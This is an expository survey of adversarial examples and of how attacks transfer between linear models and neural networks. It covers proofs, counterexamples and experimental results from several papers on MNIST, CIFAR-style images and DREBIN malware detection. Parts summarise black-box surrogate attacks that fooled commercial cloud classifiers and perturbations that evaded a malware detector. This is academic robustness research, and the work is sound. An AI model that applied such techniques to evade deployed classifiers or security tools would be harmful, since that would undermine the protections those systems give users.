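Some tasks have a robust cue that no linear classifier can use. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, construct such a task from square images that contain a single bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small amount *a* to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract *a* from every pixel of the horizontal ones. A person would notice the direction of the line, but the slight difference in total brightness separates the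 classes just as well.

With four pixels, let x₁ and x₂ be the left column and x₃ and x₄ the right. The linear classifier ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − 1 makes no errors, but it relies entirely on brightness and scores every image at 2a or −2a. Its weights have a 2-norm of 1, so the boundary is only 2a away. No other error-free linear classifier does better on average. For comparison, Fawzi and colleagues use the quadratic classifier

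x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃).

The quadratic classifier scores vertical images at 1 and horizontal ones at −1 whatever the value of a, because adding the same amount to every pixel cancels out of both brackets. The smallest perturbation that reaches its decision boundary has a 2-norm of 1/√2, or about 0.707. With a = 0.05, the corresponding figure for the linear classifier is 0.1, so the quadratic classifier is about seven times as robust on this measure.

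The quadratic classifier's gradient also depends on the input. It is (1, 1, −1, −1) for a line in the left column and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for a line in the right column, although both images belong to the vertical class. Following the gradient is not the best attack. Moving a left-column image a distance t against its gradient changes both brackets from 1 to 1 − t, so the score becomes (1 − t)², which falls to zero at a distance of 1 and then rises again without ever turning negative. Making x₁ and x₄ equal instead brings the score to zero at a distance of 0.707, and moving slightly further in the same direction flips the label.

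Fawzi and colleagues generalise the example with two upper limits on robustness, which they measure as ρ, the average 2-norm distance from an input to the boundary. Let R be the error rate, M the largest 2-norm of any input, and p₊ and p₋ the shares of the two classes. For a linear classifier whose constant is at most M‖w‖₂ in absolute value,

ρ ≤ ‖p₊m₊ − p₋m₋‖₂ + M(|p₊ − p₋| + 4R),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the classes. For a quadratic classifier xᵀAx,

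ρ ≤ 2√(K‖p₊C₊ − p₋C₋‖∗ + 2MKR).

C₊ and C₋ contain the average products of each pair of features in the two classes, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The matrix A must have both positive and negative eigenvalues, and K limits how far its largest and smallest eigenvalues can differ in absolute value. An accurate linear classifier is therefore fragile whenever the two classes have similar averages, while an accurate quadratic one may still be robust if the average products of their features differ. These limits can rule out robustness but cannot guarantee it. In the four-pixel example with a = 0.05, the linear limit is 0.1, which the best classifier achieves. The quadratic limit is 2.19, about three times the actual value of 0.707.

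Fawzi and colleagues then trained SVMs on two real tasks, after scaling every image to a 2-norm of 1. The table gives test errors and average distances to the boundary. For comparison, the average distance from a training image to the nearest image of the other class was 0.72 for the digits and 0.39 for the photographs.

| SVM | Digits 4 and 5: error | Distance | Airplanes and cars: error | Distance |
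|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

The nonlinear models were more accurate on both the digits and the photographs. They were also harder to fool on the digits, but on the photographs most were no harder to fool than the linear SVM. The robustness gain on the digits may be partly an artefact, because the search for small perturbations can miss the smallest one when the classifier is nonlinear. In convolutional networks with similar error rates, adding a second hidden layer increased robustness, but a third added little and wider layers almost nothing. Perturbations with only about 0.3% of the image's 2-norm still changed the predictions of two much deeper networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

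### Radial basis function networks

Each unit in an RBF network responds most strongly at a centre μ, and its output falls towards zero with distance. With one feature and an output of exp(−(x − μ)²), the confidence is 1 at the centre and 0.018 at a distance of 2. In a logistic regression model, by contrast, confidence increases as an input moves further into the positive side.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attacked a shallow RBF network on MNIST using FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed images, but its average confidence on these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test images. Under the same attack, a linear softmax classifier had an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the images with an average confidence of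 97.6%. The paper calls RBF networks naturally immune in the sense that they have low confidence when fooled. This protects a system only if it rejects low-confidence predictions. Also, a single FGSM step may not find the worst perturbation for such a nonlinear model.

The low confidence comes with poor generalisation, because an RBF unit responds only near its centre and does not recognise a digit that has moved or changed shape. The paper also tested deeper models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every model nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error on its training data. *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) later trained a variant of RBF units by replacing the true derivatives of the exponential and the maximum with substitutes. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018) reports that deep RBF networks resisted attacks, especially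 FGSM, much better than an ordinary convolutional network. Rejecting more inputs increased this resistance but cut clean accuracy from 98% to 95%.

### Whether training finds a robust function

The universal approximation theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but it does not guarantee that training will find it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that ordinary training rewards correct answers on the training data, not resistance to perturbations. In the paper's experiments, training a larger maxout network on a mixture of clean and FGSM examples reduced the error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. This shows that the training objective affects resistance to the attack, though a stronger attack could raise the error above 17.9%.

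For some simple networks, gradient training provably finds a less robust solution than the network could represent. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) describes a setting with d input features where one two-layer ReLU network withstands perturbations of size √d, but gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a network that much smaller perturbations can fool. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a similar result for clustered data and shows that the fragile networks still generalise well, so good test accuracy does not reveal the problem. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that, for data with k clusters, gradient descent learns a network whose robust radius is smaller than that of the best known network by a factor proportional to √k.

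## Attack directions that fool a linear classifier but not a network

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) studies when an attacker who can inspect only a linear model can use its weights to find a direction that also fools a network. In the paper, a vector v is an adversarial direction for a classifier at an input x if the classifier labels x correctly but gives x + cv a different label for some c > 0. The definition puts no limit on c, so the theorems concern whether the same direction fools both models, even if each needs a different c.

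One attack direction provably fools every linear classifier that separates a given dataset, and another provably fools every network in a certain class. The network direction also fools the linear classifiers, but the linear direction can fail on the networks.

### One direction for every linear separator

Two linear classifiers can label the same training data perfectly and still have conflicting attack directions. Suppose the training points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are positive and (0, −1) is negative. The classifiers 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5 and −3x₁ + 2x₂ + 1.5 both label all three correctly. For the first classifier, the best 2-norm attack on a positive input moves it along (−3, −2). Adding (−3, −2) lowers the first classifier's score by 13 but raises the second's by 5, which moves the input further toward the second classifier's positive side.

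The weight vector of the maximum-margin classifier gives an attack direction that works on both of the other classifiers. A linear classifier's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point, and a linear SVM that allows no training errors finds the classifier with the largest margin. For the three points, this is f(x) = x₂, whose boundary is the horizontal axis, at distance 1 from each point. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is w* = (0, 1). Moving a positive point along −w* = (0, −1) lowers both of the other classifiers' scores by 2 per unit of distance.

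Charles and colleagues prove that this always works. If a training point has label y, moving it far enough along −yw* changes its label under every linear classifier that separates the data. The proof has four steps:

1. The vector w* is a weighted sum of the training points, w* = Σαᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σαᵢyᵢ = 0. This is a standard property of SVMs. In the example, α is ¼ for each positive point and ½ for the negative one.
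2. Let w·x + b be any linear classifier that separates the data. Then yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every training point.
3. Multiply each of these inequalities by αᵢ and add them up. The left side becomes w·w* + bΣαᵢyᵢ, which is just w·w*. At least one αᵢ is positive, so w·w* > 0.
4. Moving a point a distance c along −yw* changes its score by −cy(w·w*). A positive score therefore falls at a constant rate, and a negative score rises at a constant rate, until it crosses zero.

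The same sum limits how far the points have to move. Let γ be the separating classifier's margin and γ* the maximum margin, and scale w to length 1. Each term in step 3 is then at least αᵢγ, and the αᵢ add up to 1/γ*, so w·w* ≥ γ/γ*. A point at distance s from the classifier's boundary therefore reaches it after moving at most sγ*/γ. For the nearest training point, s = γ, so this limit is γ*. If all the training points move slightly further than γ*, every separating classifier mislabels at least one of them.

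The theorem of Charles and colleagues does not imply their further claim that a single distance is enough for every training point and every separating classifier. For example, let (0, 1) and (10, 1) be positive and (0, −1) negative. The maximum-margin direction is again (0, 1), and γ* = 1. The classifier kx₁ + x₂ separates the data for any positive k. Moving straight down, (0, 1) reaches the classifier's boundary after a distance of 1, but (10, 1) must move 10k + 1, which grows without limit as k increases.

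Another theorem covers two linear classifiers trained separately on independent samples of n examples each, without requiring either to label its whole sample correctly. Suppose that every input has a 2-norm of at most R, that both weight vectors have a 2-norm of at most B, and that each classifier scores at least a share 1 − ρ of its own sample on the correct side by 1 or more. If the two training procedures are independent, then with probability at least 1 − 4/n² a single direction works on both classifiers (with its sign reversed for the other label) for at least

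(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each sample. The proof first shows that each classifier is probably right about most of the other's sample, then applies the previous theorem to the examples that both label correctly. With n = 10,000, ρ = 0.05 and BR = 10, the direction works for at least 5,786 examples in each sample. With BR = 40 the formula gives a negative number, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

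The results extend to linear models with more than two classes. An attack on class k uses the maximum-margin direction between k and another class l. Moving an input against this direction eventually lowers class k's score below class l's, so the label changes, though a third class may end up with the highest score.

### A shared direction for some ReLU networks

Charles and colleagues restrict the network architecture, mainly to one hidden layer and no negative output weights. These networks label an input positive when the output exceeds a threshold. The two-unit network from the background section is one example, with output weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5.

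The set of inputs that such a network labels negative is convex: it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Each unit's output max(0, z) is a convex function of the input, so its graph never rises above the line segment joining two points on it. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is also convex. So if the network's output is at or below the threshold at two inputs, it is at or below the threshold everywhere between them.

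To find the shared direction, pick any negative training point p and any positive training point q, and let v = q − p. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A network that labels q positive has q outside its negative region. Because that region is convex, some flat hyperplane separates it from q. In other words, there are a vector u and a number t such that u·x ≤ t for every input x that the network labels negative, but u·q > t.
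2. Since the network labels p negative, u·p ≤ t. Hence u·v = u·q − u·p > 0.
3. Adding cv to any negative input x raises u·x by c(u·v). For large enough c the total exceeds t, so x + cv is outside the negative region and the network labels it positive.

The direction v depends only on the two training points, so it works on every network in the class that labels p and q correctly, and on every input that such a network labels negative, including inputs outside the training set. In their proof, Charles and colleagues describe the negative region as an intersection of half-spaces and claim that v points out of all of them. This is not always true, but the proof needs only one half-space that excludes q.

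The direction q − p also works on linear classifiers, because a linear classifier's negative region is a half-space, which is convex. A linear classifier that labels both points correctly scores q higher than p, so w·(q − p) > 0, and moving any negative input along q − p raises its score at a constant rate.

However, the theorem gives no reason to expect a small perturbation to succeed. Adding v to p produces q, a real example of the positive class, so a classifier that changes its answer between p and q may be correct. Other negative inputs may need much larger perturbations.

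The restriction on output weights, which ordinary training does not enforce, also matters. With one feature, the network max(0, x) − 2max(0, x − 1) has one negative output weight. It labels inputs between 0 and 2 positive and all others negative. An input at −1 must move right to change its label and an input at 3 must move left, so no single direction changes both labels.

### A linear direction that never flips the network

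Even within this restricted class, the maximum-margin direction can fail. Take the three training points again and the network

g(x) = max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − ½),

which labels an input positive when g(x) > 0. Its output is 0.5 at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and 0 at (0, −1), so it labels all three points correctly. This network replaces the one printed in the appendix of Charles and colleagues' 2018 version, which labels all three points negative.

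The network's negative region is the vertical strip where x₁ is between −½ and ½, while the linear classifier's is everything on or below the horizontal axis. The table shows how far the negative point (0, −1) has to move in each direction to reach each boundary, beyond which its label changes.

| Direction | Distance for the linear classifier | Distance for the network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the maximum-margin direction | 1 | Never reaches it |
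| (1, 0) | Never reaches it | 0.5 |
| (1, 2), from the negative point to (1, 1) | 1.118 | 1.118 |

Moving along (0, 1) leaves x₁ at 0, so the point stays in the strip however far it goes. Moving along (1, 0) takes it out of the strip but leaves the linear score at −1. The direction (1, 2) is the difference between a positive and a negative training point, so by the convexity argument it must work on both models. Along this direction, the point reaches both boundaries at (0.5, 0). No shorter perturbation reaches both, because reaching the network's boundary takes a sideways move of at least 0.5 and reaching the linear classifier's takes an upward move of at least 1.

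The network is less robust than the linear classifier here, because all three training points are at distance 0.5 from the network's boundary, compared with 1 from the linear classifier's. An attack designed for the network therefore needs a perturbation only half as large. But an evaluator who tested the network only along the maximum-margin direction would find no adversarial examples at any distance.

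The failure along (0, 1) might seem to depend on the strip being exactly vertical. With this network, any sideways component does eventually change the label, although the direction (0.01, 1) takes a distance of about 50. A small change to the network removes even this possibility. Subtracting ¼x₂ inside both units gives

max(0, x₁ − ¼x₂ − ½) + max(0, −x₁ − ¼x₂ − ½).

This network also labels the three points correctly, but its negative region is a wedge that widens upwards. An attack that starts from (0, −1) and moves in any direction within 14 degrees of (0, 1) now never leaves the negative region. An attack in the direction (1, 2) still succeeds, again reaching both boundaries at (0.5, 0).

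The example also shows why the theorem for networks covers only one label. In the strip network, (1, 1) must move left to become negative and (−1, 1) must move right, so no single direction changes both labels. The positive region has two separate parts, so the convexity argument does not apply to it. Charles and colleagues also consider networks that label an input positive only when every hidden unit is active. For these networks, the positive region is the convex one, so the shared direction works for positive inputs instead.

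The lack of a distance limit weakens the theorems about shared directions, because a direction that succeeds only after a long move may be useless to an attacker who can make only small changes. The counterexample is stronger without a limit, since a direction that fails at every distance also fails for small changes. The counterexample therefore proves the third premise of the argument, that a direction which defeats a linear classifier can fail to fool a network, but experiments are needed to measure how often this happens with trained networks.

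### The MNIST experiment

Charles and colleagues tested transfer in both directions on MNIST. They trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 moderately sized neural networks, each on 10,000 images drawn at random from the training set. They attacked each model on 1,000 random test images, using PGD with 40 steps of size 0.01 and max-norm budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. For each budget, this gave 50,000 adversarial examples from SVMs and 50,000 from networks, and they added 50,000 images with random perturbations for comparison. They measured each model's accuracy on all three sets. When a model was tested on examples from its own type, only one in 50 came from an attack on that model, so the results mostly reflect transfer.

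Both types of model were fairly robust to random perturbations. The other results were:

- **Against SVMs**, examples from SVMs were the most effective. Examples from networks were less effective, but still did much more damage than random perturbations.
- **Against networks**, examples from other networks were often effective, although the models had trained on different random samples. Examples from SVMs did only slightly better than random perturbations.

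The asymmetry matches the theory, but the experiment does not test the theorems directly. The networks were deeper than those in the theorems, had ten classes, and had no restriction on the signs of their output weights. The attacks were also limited in size, and each followed the gradient of one model at one image instead of a direction shared by many models. The SVM examples may therefore have failed because their directions were wrong for the networks, or because the directions could work but the perturbations were too small. Repeating the test with larger versions of the same perturbations would help separate these explanations.

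The attack settings could also affect the comparison at large budgets. Forty steps of 0.01 change a pixel by 0.40 only if every step goes in the same direction. A network's gradient can change sign along the path, so its perturbations may have used less of the budget than the SVMs' did. If so, the experiment understates how well attacks from networks transfer, but this would not explain why SVM attacks had weak results on networks.

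Charles and colleagues suggest more generally that attacks computed on complex models are more likely to transfer than attacks computed on simple ones. Their experiment compares only two types of model on one dataset, and later evidence on surrogate models has called the conjecture into question. Transfer also depends on more than the type of model used to compute the attack, since examples computed on Szegedy and colleagues' heavily regularised linear classifier fooled networks almost half the time.

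### Trained networks on which linear directions work

The three-point counterexample uses hand-chosen weights and shows only that the maximum-margin direction need not transfer. On some data, training provably produces a network to which it does transfer. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, study networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which output z when z is positive and a fixed fraction of z when it is negative. They assume the training inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning the dot product of any two is very small compared with their squared lengths. For standard Gaussian inputs, this requires the number of features to grow at least roughly as the square of the number of examples.

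Under these conditions, if gradient flow reaches a low enough training loss, the network's weights converge in direction to a solution with a linear decision boundary. The network's score is still nonlinear, but it always assigns the same label as a linear classifier that separates the training data. By the theorem of Charles and colleagues, the maximum-margin direction must therefore change the label of every training point.

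The distance is also bounded in this case. If the network has as many units with positive output weights as with negative ones, Frei and colleagues' result implies that the margin of its linear boundary is more than half the largest possible among linear classifiers without a constant term. The earlier bound sγ*/γ also applies to such classifiers, so moving a training point along their maximum-margin direction changes its label within twice the shortest distance to the boundary. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) shows that the agreement can be even closer, since training a leaky ReLU network on linearly separable data with a suitable symmetry leads to the maximum-margin linear classifier itself.

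Ordinary ReLU networks can share an attack direction with a linear model too. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* proves that, when the training inputs are nearly orthogonal and neither class is too rare, a single short vector changes the network's predicted label for every training point when it is added to the points in one class and subtracted from those in the other. The vector is proportional to Σyᵢxᵢ, the weight vector of a linear classifier that sums the training examples multiplied by their labels. The network's output weights can have either sign, so this result covers networks outside the class that Charles and colleagues studied. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* extends the result to test points from well-separated clusters, with a perturbation that depends only on the data distribution.

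The assumptions of these theorems don't fit the MNIST experiment, so the theorems don't conflict with its results. Two images of the same digit usually have much of their ink in the same place, so they are far from orthogonal. The networks in the experiment also had more layers than the theorems allow.

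## How data and learned features decide whether attacks transfer

Linear attack directions provably fool some networks trained on nearly orthogonal data, yet perturbations computed on linear SVMs had little effect on networks on MNIST. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for an explanation in the data and in the features each model computes from them. They examined the hypothesis that adversarial examples computed on one model will fool another if both models are accurate on the same task and vulnerable to such examples. If this were true, a model could resist transferred attacks only by also resisting attacks computed on itself. The hypothesis held in a limited form on some data and failed on other data.

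### The class-mean perturbation

An attacker can build a perturbation from the data without training a model. Let m₊ and m₋ be the average inputs of the positive and negative classes, and let h = ½(m₊ − m₋). The class-mean perturbation moves positive inputs along −h and negative inputs along h.

Suppose the two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors. The perturbation works for the following reason:

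1. Multiply each score by the true label y to get a signed score, which is positive when the classifier is right. The average signed score is ½(w·m₊ + b) − ½(w·m₋ + b) = w·h.
2. Every signed score is positive, so w·h > 0.
3. Adding −yh to each input lowers every signed score by w·h, which brings the average down to zero. Any longer move in the same direction makes the average negative, so the classifier must mislabel at least some inputs.

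In the four-pixel task of Fawzi and colleagues, images of vertical lines are slightly brighter than images of horizontal ones, and the perturbation h can fool a linear classifier but not a quadratic one. With a = 0.05, h adds 0.05 to every pixel and has a 2-norm of 0.1. Subtracting h from a vertical image lowers the linear classifier's score from 0.1 to 0. Subtracting any multiple of h leaves the quadratic classifier's score unchanged, because equal changes to all four pixels do not affect it.

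To cover nonlinear models, Tramèr and colleagues write a classifier as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features. For a quadratic classifier, φ computes products of pairs of inputs. For a network, it consists of every layer except the last. The three steps above still apply to the features, with h replaced by h_φ, half the difference between the average feature vectors of the two classes. But the attacker changes the input, not the features, so the outcome depends on how an input perturbation r moves the features. Tramèr and colleagues split this movement into two parts:

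φ(x + r) − φ(x) = αh_φ + βk,

where k is perpendicular to h_φ and has the same length. The first part lowers the signed score when −yα is positive, while the second may help or hinder the attack. Let Δ be the cosine of the angle between w and h_φ. Their theorem states that the class-mean perturbation fools the model with non-zero probability if Δ is much larger than the error rate and

average of −yα ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ)/Δ) × average of |β|.

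The factor (1 − Δ)/Δ is too small because the proof assumes that the cosine between w and k is at most 1 − Δ, when it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). In the four-pixel task, if the features are the four products in the quadratic classifier's formula, a class-mean perturbation with a 2-norm of 4 meets the printed condition (1.54 against a required 1.32) even though it does not change the score. With √(1 − Δ²)/Δ as the factor, the required value rises to 4.19 and the perturbation correctly fails the condition.

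The corrected theorem still guarantees only that the perturbation fools the model on some inputs. How many it fools is a matter for experiment.

### Results on 3s and 7s

Tramèr and colleagues applied a class-mean perturbation with a 2-norm of 4 to MNIST 3s and 7s, which is a root-mean-square change of at most 0.143 per pixel. The digits remained easy to read, though some images showed a faint trace of the other digit.

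| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the perturbation | Δ | Meets the printed condition on features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Guessing would give about 50%, so three of the four models did no better than chance. Because the perturbation doesn't use any model's weights, this is strong evidence that the data can create a weakness that linear and nonlinear models share.

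The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, resisted best, though it still misclassified 24% of the perturbed images. Its final weights had the highest cosine with the class-mean difference in feature space, yet its earlier layers do not reliably turn the input perturbation into a shift along that direction, so its resistance comes from those layers.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that every accurate quadratic classifier for this task must be vulnerable to the perturbation, because all quadratic classifiers share the same φ. That conclusion relies on the condition as printed, but the correct factor at Δ = 0.51 is 1.69, not 0.96, so the "yes" for the quadratic features needs rechecking. The measured accuracies do not depend on the theorem.

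The perturbation also worked on other tasks. Perturbing images of all ten digits by the sign of the difference between two class averages, with a max-norm limit of 0.3, reduced accuracy to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, a collection of malicious and legitimate Android applications, a linear model and a network both started with accuracy above 94%. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of the 1,000 binary features reduced accuracy to 65% for the linear model and 72% for the network.

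### Two pixels that stop the transfer

One-step gradient attacks with a 2-norm of 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic classifier more than 60% of the time on unmodified images of 3s and 7s. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels near the centre of every image, allowing negative values, so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. This is an XOR pattern, in which the sign of the two pixels' product identifies the digit perfectly.

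A linear classifier cannot use this pattern. Suppose the two pixels, p₁ and p₂, are each 0.5 or −0.5, and both sign combinations are equally common within each class. With weights u and v, the pixels contribute ½(u + v) to the score of half the 7s and −½(u + v) to the score of the other half. For the 3s, the contributions are ½(u − v) and −½(u − v). The average contribution is zero in both classes, so the linear classifier has to rely on the strokes of the digit. A quadratic classifier can use the product p₁p₂, which is 0.25 for every 7 and −0.25 for every 3.

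Both classifiers remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The ordinary gradient attack on the linear model changes the strokes but not the sign of the product, while the attack on the quadratic model does the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues describe this second attack as flipping the sign of the two centre pixels, but flipping both leaves their product unchanged, so the attacker should flip only one.

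This disproves the general hypothesis, but it gives little protection against an attacker who knows about both models. If fooling the linear model takes a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4, and setting one centre pixel to zero takes one of 0.5, doing both takes √(16 + 0.25) ≈ 4.03.

The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a related account by Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features in the dataset. These features predict the label, but a small perturbation can change them. Models that learn the same non-robust features should then share adversarial examples even if their architectures differ. The XOR experiment qualifies this account, because both of its classifiers learned from the same images. Transfer depends both on the features in the data and on which of them each model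 can represent and comes to rely on. However, Tramèr and colleagues altered the images artificially and left open whether any natural dataset separates two kinds of model so cleanly.

### How many attack directions two networks share

The gradient is only one of many directions in which a perturbation may make a network misclassify a given input. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many mutually perpendicular directions cause misclassification. At most 1/c² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least c with the gradient, because the squares of their cosines add up to no more than 1. With c = 0.2, the limit is 25. Tramèr and colleagues also showed how to construct that many directions if the input has enough features.

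On MNIST, with perturbations of 2-norm 5, "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" found an average of 44.28 orthogonal directions that fooled one fully connected network, of which 24.87 also fooled a deeper one. Random perturbations of the same size within the space spanned by these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. For two convolutional networks, it found 15.18 directions that fooled the first, and only 2.24 of those also fooled the second.

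These counts bear on the step from premise 2 to premise 3. A linear surrogate supplies one direction for each class. If a network's gradients at different inputs are mutually perpendicular, that direction can have a cosine of 0.2 or more with at most 25 of them. So the more the gradient turns between inputs, the worse a fixed direction fits. But a poor fit may be enough. On the first network, attacks succeeded along 44 equally aligned directions, even though each had a cosine of only 0.15 with the gradient, an angle of 81 degrees. With a large budget, a fixed perturbation can fool a network at many inputs even when the best direction varies a great deal between them.

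Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries along the same line. For one pair of fully connected networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. A perturbation of 2-norm 5 therefore goes well past both on average, and adversarially training the second network did not widen the gap enough to change this. For most pairs drawn from logistic regression, an SVM and a network, the gap between the boundaries was also smaller than the distance from the image to the first model's boundary.

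Attacks computed on the SVM were an exception, with much larger gaps. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this is because their SVM handles ten classes by training a separate classifier to tell each digit from all the others. If Charles and colleagues' SVMs worked the same way, this may explain some of the weak transfer from SVMs to networks.

### An early comparison of five kinds of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured how well attacks transfer between different kinds of model. They trained a convolutional network, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier on 50,000 MNIST digits. They also combined the five into an ensemble that outputs the most common answer. They attacked the network and logistic regression using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, and tuned the SVM attack to produce a similar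 average change, about 11.5% of a pixel's range. The decision tree attack made much smaller changes, averaging about 1%.

The success of the attacks depended heavily on the target:

- The SVM misclassified 91.43% of the examples computed on logistic regression, the decision tree 87.42% and the ensemble 44.14%.
- The network was the hardest target. It misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the source.
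- As a source, logistic regression beat the network against every other kind of target, but not when the target was itself a network.

The network's results fit the claim that linear attacks often fail to fool nonlinear models, but they do not show that the network was robust. Even FGSM examples computed on the network itself fooled it at most 38.27% of the time, so a single gradient step was a weak attack on this model.

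Papernot and colleagues also trained five logistic regression models and five neural networks, each on a separate set of 10,000 digits, and raised the FGSM budget to 0.3 so that the attack fooled the source model on nearly every image. Adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models at rates above 94%, and between networks at rates of at least 49%. The algebra predicts a high rate between linear models if similar data produce similar weight vectors.

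A linear surrogate was nevertheless good enough for a practical attack. Papernot and colleagues used logistic regression surrogates, each trained with 800 queries to its target, to make classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial inputs, respectively. Such a surrogate may imitate a network only loosely. *Transferability in Machine Learning* reports that, in experiments with simulated targets, the best logistic regression surrogate agreed with a convolutional network on only 69.20% of test digits, compared with 89.28% for a surrogate with the same architecture as the target.

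### Gradient size, alignment and simpler surrogates

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived an approximate formula for the damage that a transferred attack does. Let g_s and g_t be the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same input. With a 2-norm budget of ε, a one-step attack on the surrogate adds εg_s/‖g_s‖₂. If the target's loss follows its tangent plane, it grows by

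ε(g_s·g_t)/‖g_s‖₂ = ε‖g_t‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the gradients. An attack computed on the target itself would raise the loss by ε‖g_t‖₂, so the cosine gives the fraction of the damage that survives the transfer.

A transferred attack can raise the loss more on a target with a large gradient than on one whose gradient is better aligned with the surrogate's. With ε = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.3 on a target whose gradient has length 5 and a cosine of 0.6 with the surrogate's. It rises by 0.4 on a target whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.2, although that is a smaller share of the increase a direct attack would cause.

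When the surrogate is linear, g_s has the same direction for every input of a class, so any variation in the cosine within that class comes from the target. The formula therefore makes premise 2 measurable, but it is only as accurate as its tangent-plane approximation. Demontis and colleagues expect it to hold for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the target is linear or only slightly curved.

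Their third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains the surrogate on different samples of the same data. An iterative attack raises the surrogate's loss step by step toward a peak. If the peaks move when the training sample changes, the target's loss may not have a peak in the same place. This factor does not appear in the formula, which describes a single step.

To test all three, Demontis and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on MNIST 8s and 9s: linear SVMs, RBF SVMs, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), fully connected networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained a simpler and a more complex version of each, and for most, the simpler version was more strongly regularised. The targets and surrogates were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images. They ran iterative gradient attacks with 2-norm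 budgets of up to 5, and repeated the experiment on ten random splits of the data.

For every kind of model that could be attacked directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. Nonlinear models also tended to make fewer errors than linear ones, but that comparison is less certain because the attacks may have missed the worst case for the nonlinear models.

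Attacks made on simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even when the surrogates were trained on only 20% of the surrogate data. The cosine similarity between two models' gradients also predicted how similar their adversarial perturbations were, and how much of a direct attack's effect remained after transfer. Tests on DREBIN supported the main findings. Complexity can be compared only within one kind of model, so the result means, for example, that a strongly regularised SVM is a better surrogate than a weakly regularised one, but not that linear models are better surrogates than networks.

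At a medium attack budget, the strongly regularised linear models and the simpler RBF SVM were among the best surrogates on average. This counts against Charles and colleagues' suggestion that attacks on complex models are more likely to transfer. But the averages cover twelve targets, six of them linear, which may favour linear surrogates. Papernot and colleagues' results showed a similar pattern, with logistic regression the better source against most targets but not against a network.

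The attack's norm also affected how robust random forests were. They were easy to fool on the digits, where a 2-norm attack changes nearly every pixel. In one tree, raising a single pixel from 0 to 0.028 crossed a threshold of 0.002. The forests were much more robust on DREBIN, because the attack could add only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

### Why the reported rates disagree

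Published transfer rates for attacks from linear models to networks range from almost zero to about half. Expressing the perturbations as a root-mean-square change per pixel makes the MNIST results easier to compare. In Papernot and colleagues' experiment, no pixel changed by more than 0.25 and the average change was about 0.115, so the root-mean-square change was at most 0.17.

| Study | Source of the perturbation | Target | Change per pixel | Examples misclassified |
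|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | Weakly regularised linear classifier | Two fully connected networks | 0.062 | 2% and 3.9% |
| Szegedy and colleagues | Heavily regularised linear classifier | Two fully connected networks | 0.14 | 48.1% and 47% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Class averages | Fully connected network | At most 0.143 | 57% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Class averages | Convolutional network | At most 0.143 | 24% |
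| Papernot and colleagues | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | At most 0.17 | Below 38.27% |

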